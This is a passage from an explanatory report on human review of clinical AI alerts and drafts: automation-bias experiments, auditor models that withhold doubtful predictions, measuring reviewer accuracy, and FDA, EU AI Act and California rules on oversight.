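Individual reviewers also differ widely. In a small experiment reported in *CARE* (2026), three clinicians checked AI summaries against the source documents. Without software, they found 70%, 63% and 20% of the important omissions, and a review took more than 11 minutes on average. With software that flagged possible omissions, they found 71%, 76% and 33%, and reviews took just as long. The second set of figures overstates the software's benefit, because an omission counted as found if the software flagged it, even if the clinician ignored the flag. The clinicians highlighted only about half of what it flagged.

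Experts don't fully agree on what counts as an omission. In *OmitEHR* (2026), two doctors judged 250 possible omissions listed by software. At least one doctor considered 141 clinically meaningful, but both agreed on only 71. A hospital that wants to measure how many omissions its reviewers catch therefore needs a written definition first.

### The work that remains after drafting

Estimates of the time AI saves can easily leave out the time spent checking its output. In *Oversight asymmetry in AI-assisted clinical documentation*, Atiku, Olakotan and colleagues (2026) examined this problem in the discharge of newborn babies from hospital, analysing 64 Reddit discussions among nurses, doctors and other health workers. In a handful of these, people said that AI made drafting faster but that they then had to check sources and correct mistakes. Some also had to reconstruct clinical reasoning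 that the drafts had left out.

Such checking could be slow, for reasons given in the discussions of newborn discharge. Nobody can tell from the record alone whether a baby is ready to go home. The nurses who have watched the baby feed know some of what matters, and the parents know some too. A doctor who signs an AI-drafted summary might have to ask several people to find out whether it is right.

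Atiku and colleagues use the term "oversight asymmetry" for situations where a reviewer is responsible for checking but lacks the time, information or authority to do it properly. The remote nurse who approved the false alert about the man with the mistyped breathing rate was in this position.

Anonymous posts can't show how common any of this is, and nobody in the study observed AI in use on a neonatal unit. But the study is a useful warning against giving clinicians more patients because drafting has become faster, before anyone has measured how long checking the drafts takes.

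### When the software is wrong and the reviewer is busy

The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues on automation bias in mammography. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms alongside suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
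|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the suggestion was wrong, even the most experienced group was wrong more than half the time. The trauma clinicians resisted bad advice much better, perhaps because most of them had already decided. Mammography ratings also involve fine distinctions between categories, which may make a wrong suggestion easier to accept.

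Time pressure seems to make mistakes caused by bad AI advice more severe, though not more common. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images. The experts worked alone first and with AI estimates two weeks later, with a time limit on half the images each time. They were more accurate overall with the AI, but bad advice overturned a correct estimate in about 7% of cases. The time limit did not make this more common, but under it the experts relied more on the AI and made larger errors when they went wrong. More experienced experts relied on the AI less.

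Mastrianni and colleagues cite two experiments with non-experts that suggest an explanation. People with less time were less likely to move away from a wrong AI prediction if they saw it before deciding, and less likely to accept the AI's advice if they had already made their own decision. Under time pressure, people apparently stick with whichever judgment came first, which for someone screening alerts is usually the software's score.

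The review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer to software more when checking its output takes more effort, and that showing the software's reasons doesn't reliably help. None of these experiments gave reviewers a growing queue, so how a heavy workload affects their accuracy is still largely unknown.

### Why rare errors are harder to catch

Suppose a reviewer doubts 90% of wrong outputs and 5% of correct ones. If 30% of outputs are wrong, nearly nine in ten of those doubts are justified, but if only 1% are wrong, fewer than one in six are. At the lower rate, the reviewer keeps investigating doubts that prove unfounded and learns to ignore small ones. Psychologists have found the same pattern in visual searches, where people miss more targets when targets are rare, and call it the prevalence effect.

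Experiments probably overstate how well reviewers would catch errors made by good software. A quarter of the trauma recommendations and 30% of the later mammogram suggestions were wrong, and few hospitals would keep using software with error rates that high. As software improves, errors become rarer and reviewers have less reason to expect them.

There is little direct evidence from health care. *The Effects of Artificial Intelligence in Quality Assessment* compared how auditors of mental health services rated care before and after they received AI recommendations. On items where an auditor agreed with the AI less than 90% of the time, the share of cases passed hardly changed. Where agreement was above 90%, some auditors began passing far more cases and others far fewer. Auditors may stop judging for themselves once the AI seems reliable, but they could equally agree with it so often because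 they already defer to it. The study did not count missed errors.

With alerts, the danger is instead that reviewers dismiss true ones. About 73% of eCART's alerts were false, so a nurse screening them would mostly confirm that patients are fine. That habit would make the nurse more likely to dismiss an alert for a patient who really is deteriorating. This would raise s in the break-even formula, the share of true alerts wrongly dismissed. The technicians who missed about a fifth of critical arrhythmias in the DeepRhythmAI comparison were also looking for rare events among many harmless ones.

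### Where checking clearly helps

People are very good at correcting some kinds of output. According to the review *For the record*, human checking cut the rate of clinically significant errors in speech recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. Speech recognition errors are common, and many are easy to see because the software often produces a word that makes no sense in context. In simulations, clinicians took 4.5 minutes on average to edit each AI-drafted note. At that pace, if one draft in 200 had a serious error, a clinician would spend 15 hours checking for each error found, even if they missed none.

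Editing can also remove correct information. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, Song, Park and colleagues had six emergency doctors in South Korea write notes for 50 cases manually and edit AI drafts for the same cases. Raters scored the notes from 1 to 5. JUCM, an urgent-care journal, reports that the edited notes scored higher than the manual ones on correctness (4.38 against 4.20) and completeness (4.23 against 4.03). But the unedited AI drafts scored 4.34 for completeness, so the doctors' edits made them slightly less complete.

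The evidence on diagnosis is less favourable. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, a meta-analysis, found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two working alone. People sometimes relied on the AI too much and sometimes too little. In a 2024 trial described in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, 50 doctors worked through written cases. Those with a language model scored 76% and those without it 74%, while the model alone scored 16 points above the doctors without it. The doctors probably struggled mostly to use good advice, whereas a review gate is meant to stop bad advice, so the trial is weak evidence of how many errors a gate would catch.

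Automation bias may also be weaker in ordinary practice than in experiments. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomized trial, looked for signs that doctors were copying a chatbot's assessments of their patients. An analysis of the doctors' notes could not reliably distinguish those who had the chatbot's help from those who didn't. This suggests that the doctors weren't copying, but the result would have been the same if they had ignored the chatbot.

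### Withholding doubtful predictions

If clinicians can't reliably tell good predictions from bad, a hospital could hide the doubtful ones. Brown, Wrenn and colleagues (2026) simulated this in *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions*, using emergency department records from Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee and a Boston hospital. The two tasks were to predict at triage which patients would die or need intensive care within a day, and to predict at discharge which would return within 30 days.

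A second model, the auditor, estimated which of the first model's predictions were likely to be wrong or highly uncertain, and the system withheld those. No clinicians took part. The researchers took the original decisions from the records and used two rules to simulate how clinicians would respond to a prediction:

- The clinician changes a decision only if the software rates the patient as sicker than the clinician did.
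- The clinician always accepts such a warning for patients who are elderly, take many medicines, have at least five chronic conditions or arrive with a severe complaint. For everyone else, the clinician accepts it 20% of the time.

The table shows how often each arrangement ranked a patient who had the bad outcome above one who didn't. The last column gives the range across three versions of the auditor.

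| Task | Clinicians alone | Software alone | All predictions shown | Doubtful ones withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triage, Vanderbilt | 77.2% | 86.8% | 79.6% | 77.3–78.4% |
| Triage, Boston | 80.4% | 88.1% | 83.7% | 80.6–81.1% |
| Discharge, Vanderbilt | 90.5% | 81.4% | 81.4% | 90.5–91.4% |
| Discharge, Boston | 92.7% | 82.9% | 82.1% | 88.5–91.7% |

Withholding predictions lost at least half of the improvement at triage, where the software was better than the clinicians. At discharge, where the clinicians were better, showing every prediction made results considerably worse, and withholding predictions undid most of that decline. The result was better than clinicians alone only at Vanderbilt, by less than one percentage point. The Boston hospital would have done best with the software switched off. When the researchers substituted artificial software that was right 95% of the time, withholding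 predictions gave worse results than showing every prediction in all four cases.

The discharge results need some caution. About half of the patients in the data count as returning within 30 days, which is very high, and the clinicians' decisions predicted these returns remarkably well. The data's definition of a return may overlap with the decision to admit. The simulation also can't show how real clinicians would react to missing predictions. Brown and colleagues worry that people who know the system hides its doubtful predictions might trust the visible ones too much.

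An auditor works almost instantly, which makes it attractive for urgent alerts. But as with the origin tags in Veritas-RPM, it would be safer to use the auditor to choose which alerts a person should review, and send the rest directly.

### What a review gate has to measure

A hospital can justify the delay only if it knows what share of false alerts its reviewers stop. Doctors in the discharge trial caught about 55% of errors. If the reviewer in the break-even example stopped 55% of false alerts instead of 80%, the longest worthwhile review would fall from nine minutes to three. Below 43%, even an instant review would do more harm than good. The hospital can estimate its reviewers' share by having a second clinician judge a random sample of alerts, including approved ones, without seeing the first verdict. It can also plant a few known errors, provided someone removes them before they affect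 a patient.

The review should also do better than a higher alert threshold, which adds no delay. In Edelson and colleagues' data, raising the NEWS threshold from 5 to 7 removed 60% of the false alerts and lost 21% of the true ones. A nurse who screens alerts at the lower threshold and only matches these figures adds delay with no benefit over the higher threshold.

Wrongly dismissed alerts are harder to count, because the hospital has to follow every patient whose alert a reviewer dismissed and find out who deteriorated. Estimating how often reviewers dismiss true alerts also takes a lot of alerts. If reviewers dismiss none of 60 true alerts, the hospital can be reasonably confident that the real rate is below 5%. To be equally confident that it is below 1%, the hospital needs 300 true alerts with none dismissed. If 30% of alerts are true, that takes 1,000 alerts, or well over a year at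 two a day. Hospitals that use the same software and review process could pool their figures.

The hospital should report the slowest 5% of reviews and the longest single wait, including alerts that nobody has reviewed yet. It should also compare reviewers' accuracy between quiet and busy hours. Suppose reviewers stop 80% of false alerts on a quiet night but only 50% when rushed, and dismiss 5% of true alerts in both cases. The longest worthwhile delay then falls from nine minutes to less than two, just when the queue is longest. A hospital that found this pattern could keep the review on quiet nights and send alerts directly on busy ones.

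## What regulators require when there is no time for review

Three American rules and one European rule affect whether a hospital can send alerts without human review on busy nights. None of them requires a person to approve every clinical alert before it goes out, but they differ in what they require instead.

### When US law treats advice as a medical device

US law can treat software as a medical device. In December 2016 the 21st Century Cures Act took some software for health professionals out of the legal definition of a device. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance dated 29 January 2026, explains how the agency applies the exemption. Software must meet all four criteria:

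1. It does not analyse medical images, signals from laboratory tests or sensors, or patterns of repeated measurements.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as symptoms, single test results or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports health professionals or gives them recommendations, without replacing or directing their judgement.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that the professional does not rely mainly on the software.

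To meet the independent-review criterion, the developer should explain in plain language which data the software uses and how it was built and tested. The software should also show the facts that matter for the patient, including which data are missing.

The FDA thinks software meant for a critical, time-sensitive decision can't meet this criterion, because the professional is unlikely to have enough time for the review. The guidance isn't binding, but it shows developers how the agency will probably treat their products.

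Two of its examples closely resemble the ward alerts in earlier sections. Software that detects sepsis or stroke from a patient's information and alerts a professional is a device. So is software that looks for deterioration in hourly oxygen and heart-rate readings. The program that flagged the invented surgical patient at 03:15 would almost certainly count as a device too. It might pass the first criterion, because a single set of vital signs from a nurse's round is generally not a "pattern", but it would still fail the fourth.

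The guidance also pairs products that do similar jobs at different speeds.

| FDA does not intend to enforce device rules | FDA regulates as a device |
|---|---|
| Predicts the risk of future cardiovascular events | Predicts the risk of a cardiovascular event in the next 24 hours |
| Recommends a care pathway for chronic low back pain | Recommends a care pathway for acute back pain from an injury or other emergency |
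| Estimates the risk of death 90 days and one year after a lung transplant | Predicts death during surgery or the hospital stay from near real-time measurements, to guide immediate escalation |

Both cardiovascular products can use the same weight, smoking history, blood pressure and blood test results. A doctor who sees a long-term risk can check these and look up the research before the next appointment, but if the software warns of a heart attack by tomorrow, the doctor has to decide now.

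Strictly, the products on the left fail the third criterion, because each gives one specific answer where the FDA expects options. The FDA has chosen not to enforce the device rules against such software if only one answer is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other three criteria. The urgent products don't qualify because they fail the independent-review criterion.

### Evidence in place of review

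A product that fails the criteria can still be sold, but it falls under the device rules. The manufacturer may need FDA clearance before selling it, must report deaths linked to it, and can expect inspections like the one that led to the Zio AT warning letter.

Regulators seem to reason that either the professional must check the software each time or they must check it before sale. If the professional has no time, evidence about the product has to replace that review.

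That evidence can replace only part of a review. Testing a score on thousands of patients can show that it misses half of those who deteriorate, which a nurse reading one chart at a time would hardly notice. But those tests can't detect a data-entry error in a later case, such as a mistyped breathing rate. The evidence also may not cover delays, as with the modified Zio AT.

The exemption for slower decisions is weak because it requires only that a professional be able to review the basis for a recommendation, not that anyone does so. The FDA lists software that helps assemble discharge papers among its examples of exempt products, provided it meets the independent-review criterion. Yet doctors in the discharge-summary trial missed most of the wrongly expanded abbreviations in the drafts they were supposed to check.

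### How the exclusion moved between 2022 and 2026

The FDA's previous final guidance, from September 2022, addressed urgency under its third criterion. Under the conditions listed in Ropes & Gray's *Is Your Clinical Decision Support Software a Medical Device* (2022), software could not support time-critical decisions, give a specific directive or replace the professional's judgement. According to JD Supra's *FDA Finalizes Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance*, the FDA used urgency to help decide whether software informed a professional's decision or took it over.

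On 6 January 2026, the FDA moved its exclusion of time-critical software to the independent-review criterion. The 29 January version deleted a leftover mention under the third criterion. Congress had not changed the statute, and the law firm Covington concludes that the FDA's overall approach to such software remains the same.

The move improves the argument. The statute requires that a professional be able to review the basis for a recommendation, and lack of time directly prevents that. It is less obvious that an urgent recommendation replaces anyone's judgement, since a doctor can reject it immediately.

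### How urgent is "time-critical"?

Critics object that the urgency test is not in the statute. BioWorld's *EBG's Thompson rips FDA guidance for CDS software as counter to intent* reports that the regulatory lawyer Brad Thompson attacked the 2022 guidance on this ground and argued that such additions restrict both developers and the doctors who use their products. Moving the test to the fourth criterion weakens this objection but doesn't remove it, because Congress asked whether software is meant to allow independent review, and the FDA has added a presumption that urgent software never does.

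The FDA has never defined "time-critical", an omission that National Law Review criticized in the 2022 guidance and Covington criticizes in the new one. The FDA's examples don't make the meaning clear. Software that uses a lung patient's age and daily step count to suggest follow-up options can be exempt, but software that predicts a hospital stay for heart failure from daily heart rate, blood pressure and similar readings is a device that supports time-critical decisions. The heart failure example gives no time horizon.

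FDA officials said at a public meeting in March 2026 that the criterion depends on whether the professional has enough time to consider the basis for the recommendation. In the transcript, FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), Aneesh Deoras explains that a warning about harm within 24 hours does not always fail the criterion. An acute-care setting does not decide the matter either, and some alerts may be exempt.

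This is more sensible than a fixed number of hours, because 20 minutes may be plenty for one decision and far too long for another. But it leaves developers unsure what counts as enough time. A company that sells 12-hour warnings to remote nurses, as in Kaiser's programme, could argue that the nurses have time to read the chart. The FDA's example of hourly deterioration alerts suggests otherwise, and it includes no exception for hospitals that add a reviewer.

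A developer could show that professionals have time to review a recommendation by measuring how long a proper review takes and comparing that with the time left to act. The measurements should include busy shifts, since a nurse with six alerts waiting has less time for each. The FDA may ask about usability tests when it doubts that software allows independent review, but it has no specific recommendations on which tests would be convincing.

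The FDA is concerned about automation bias, in which people may follow wrong advice from software or fail to act because the software did not prompt them. It reasons that urgency makes both errors more likely by leaving no time to consider other information. Another objection is that doctors make urgent decisions all day. *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice*, a commentary from the law firm Cooley, adds that the FDA supports its concern with a single 2004 article from an aeronautics institute.

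The pathology experiment supports this only partly, since the time limit made mistakes caused by bad AI advice larger but no more common.

The FDA's position doesn't depend much on that result, though. A clinician with 30 seconds can't check how the software calculated a score, whether or not haste makes people more trusting. Doctors who decide quickly are using knowledge they already have, so their speed doesn't mean they can audit a program as quickly.

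### Notifications about urgent scans

Software that analyses scans fails the first criterion regardless of how much time there is for review. The FDA created a separate category in January 2020 for products that pick out urgent scans. The FDA's *Classification of the Radiological Computer Aided Triage and Notification Software* (2020) put these products in class II, the middle of the three risk classes for devices, and set special requirements for them. The rule is section 892.2080 of title 21 of the US Code of Federal Regulations.

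The software notifies clinicians chosen in advance, such as the stroke team, that a scan needs urgent attention. Under the definition in FDA's *Product Classification*, it gives them no information from its image analysis beyond the triage and notification. The regulation also bars it from marking a spot on the original image, such as by outlining a clot, and from removing scans from the reading queue. By default, a radiologist still reads every scan as usual, whether or not the software flags it.

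Typical error rates show why the full reading has to follow. Suppose a hospital takes 1,000 scans and 100 show the condition. At the average error rates in the FDA researchers' queueing study, the software flags 95 of those 100, along with 99 scans that don't show the condition, so about half the notifications are false. Only the ordinary reading can find the five patients it misses. A product designed to find blocked arteries also doesn't look for a tumour on the same scan.

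The same arrangement applies outside emergencies. Innolitics summarizes the clearance of a product that flags suspicious screening mammograms within the radiologist's normal worklist. The product's sensitivity was 84.4%, so a clinic that read only the flagged mammograms would miss nearly one in six of the cases the software was meant to find.

This is the closest US regulation comes to the provisional alert. The message goes out immediately, a full human reading follows, and the message contains too little information for anyone to treat a patient based on it alone. The one difference is that the rule doesn't provide for a second message to withdraw a false notification. The specialist normally learns that it was false by looking at the scan.

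The category also shows what evidence regulators can require in place of review. According to FindLaw's *Radiological computer aided triage and notification software*, manufacturers must test how accurate the algorithm is and how well the triage works, for instance how much sooner the chosen clinicians review flagged images. They must report the statistical uncertainty and break the results down by factors such as disease stage and scanner. These requirements cover speed as well as accuracy, which is more than the Zio AT clearance did. But the Houston stroke trial found that faster review doesn't guarantee a better recovery.

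### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

The AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, sets extra requirements for "high-risk" systems, which include much medical software. European Commission's *Article 14* gives the current text of the article on human oversight. The company that provides a high-risk system must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Some safeguards can be part of the product, and the company can specify others for the hospital to carry out. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge of oversight must be able to:

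- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for faults
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse an output, or decide not to use the system
- interrupt the system so that it stops in a safe state.

The list does not include approval before each output. The same article requires such approval only for software that identifies people remotely from their faces or other physical features. Nobody may act on a match from that software until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. Since the legislators limited this check to one use, they probably didn't mean to impose it on clinical alerts.

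*Recital 73*, part of the explanatory text that accompanies the Act, says that the two-person check should not cause unnecessary delays and that a record in the system's logs may be enough to document the check.

A direct alert therefore seems compatible with Article 14, which allows staff to disregard an output. A response nurse does this by examining the patient and standing the team down. A provisional alert can also comply, but a hospital that can't recall a false alert would have trouble showing that its staff can reverse one.

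Stopping in a safe state is harder for alert software than for a machine with moving parts. If someone switches the software off without warning, staff may assume the silence means patients are well, as happened with the heart monitors. To stop safely, the software would have to notify the ward that alerts have ended and that nurses need to rely on their own observations.

The article is rather weak on automation bias. It requires companies to enable overseers to remain aware of the bias, but it doesn't limit how often people may accept wrong outputs or require anyone to measure this. Awareness may not help much. Wrong suggestions misled even very experienced radiologists in the mammography experiment, and nobody has shown that a reminder would have prevented it. The general requirement that oversight be effective could matter more if regulators ask for evidence of effectiveness.

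In the United States, the opportunity for independent review can help take software out of device regulation. But in the EU, adding a human reviewer doesn't stop a system from being high-risk, according to the law firm Arthur Cox's summary of draft guidelines that the European Commission issued in May 2026. Human oversight is one of the duties that follow from high-risk status. The guidelines are not binding, according to the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026), and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively.

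### When Article 14 will apply to medical devices

Article 14 doesn't apply to AI in medical devices yet. It was originally due to apply from 2 August 2027, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* postponed that date by a year because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

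| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for the Commission to specify which AI Act duties can be limited because product law already covers them |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules begin for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include triage of emergency patients |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules begin for AI in regulated products, including medical devices |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

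The 2028 date covers AI systems that are medical devices, or safety components of them, if an outside body must assess the device before sale. Software that informs diagnosis or treatment generally needs this assessment. A product that also triages emergency patients may have to meet the earlier date.

Many products in use today may never have to comply. If a company has lawfully sold one unit of a system before the rules begin, it can keep selling the same model without meeting them as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. An alert program first sold in July 2028 could run unchanged for years without meeting Article 14, unless it is intended for public authorities, which may include some public hospitals. The exemption for older products spares hospitals from replacing working software, but it gives companies a reason to put off redesigning it.

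Article 14 may apply only in part. The 2026 regulation lets the Commission limit specific duties, including human oversight, where product law gives equal or better protection. CADE's *Council of the EU adopts AI simplification regulation under Omnibus VII* lists medical devices among the sectors affected. The Commission cannot lower the overall level of protection. Until it publishes the details, companies can't be sure how much of Article 14 their devices will have to meet, and for now a hospital can't cite the article as its reason for reviewing every alert.

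### AI-written messages to patients in California

California's Assembly Bill 3030, in force since January 2025, covers messages to patients rather than alerts to staff. It applies to hospitals, clinics and doctors' offices that use generative AI to write or speak to patients about their clinical information. The message must include a disclaimer that AI generated it and clear instructions for reaching a person. The disclaimer goes at the beginning of a letter or email and stays visible throughout an online chat. Messages about appointments and bills are exempt.

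Neither requirement applies if a licensed or certified health care provider has read and reviewed the message. A clinic can therefore either review a message or label it.

Suppose a blood test shows dangerously high potassium at 22:00, and the clinic's software drafts a message telling the patient to go to an emergency department. The clinic can send it at once with the disclaimer and a telephone number, or wait for a doctor to read it and leave both out. Adding the disclaimer causes no delay, so the clinic has no legal reason to hold an urgent message overnight. A telephone call would still be safer, because the patient may be asleep.

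The law is less convincing for routine messages because it doesn't define how careful the review must be. A provider who skims a draft for two seconds can legally remove the disclaimer, just like one who checks the draft against the chart. The patient then has no sign that software wrote the message. HL7's guide, by contrast, keeps the AI label on a result after a person approves it. A California clinic can keep a similar label in its own records, even when the message carries no disclaimer, so that it can trace an error back to the draft.
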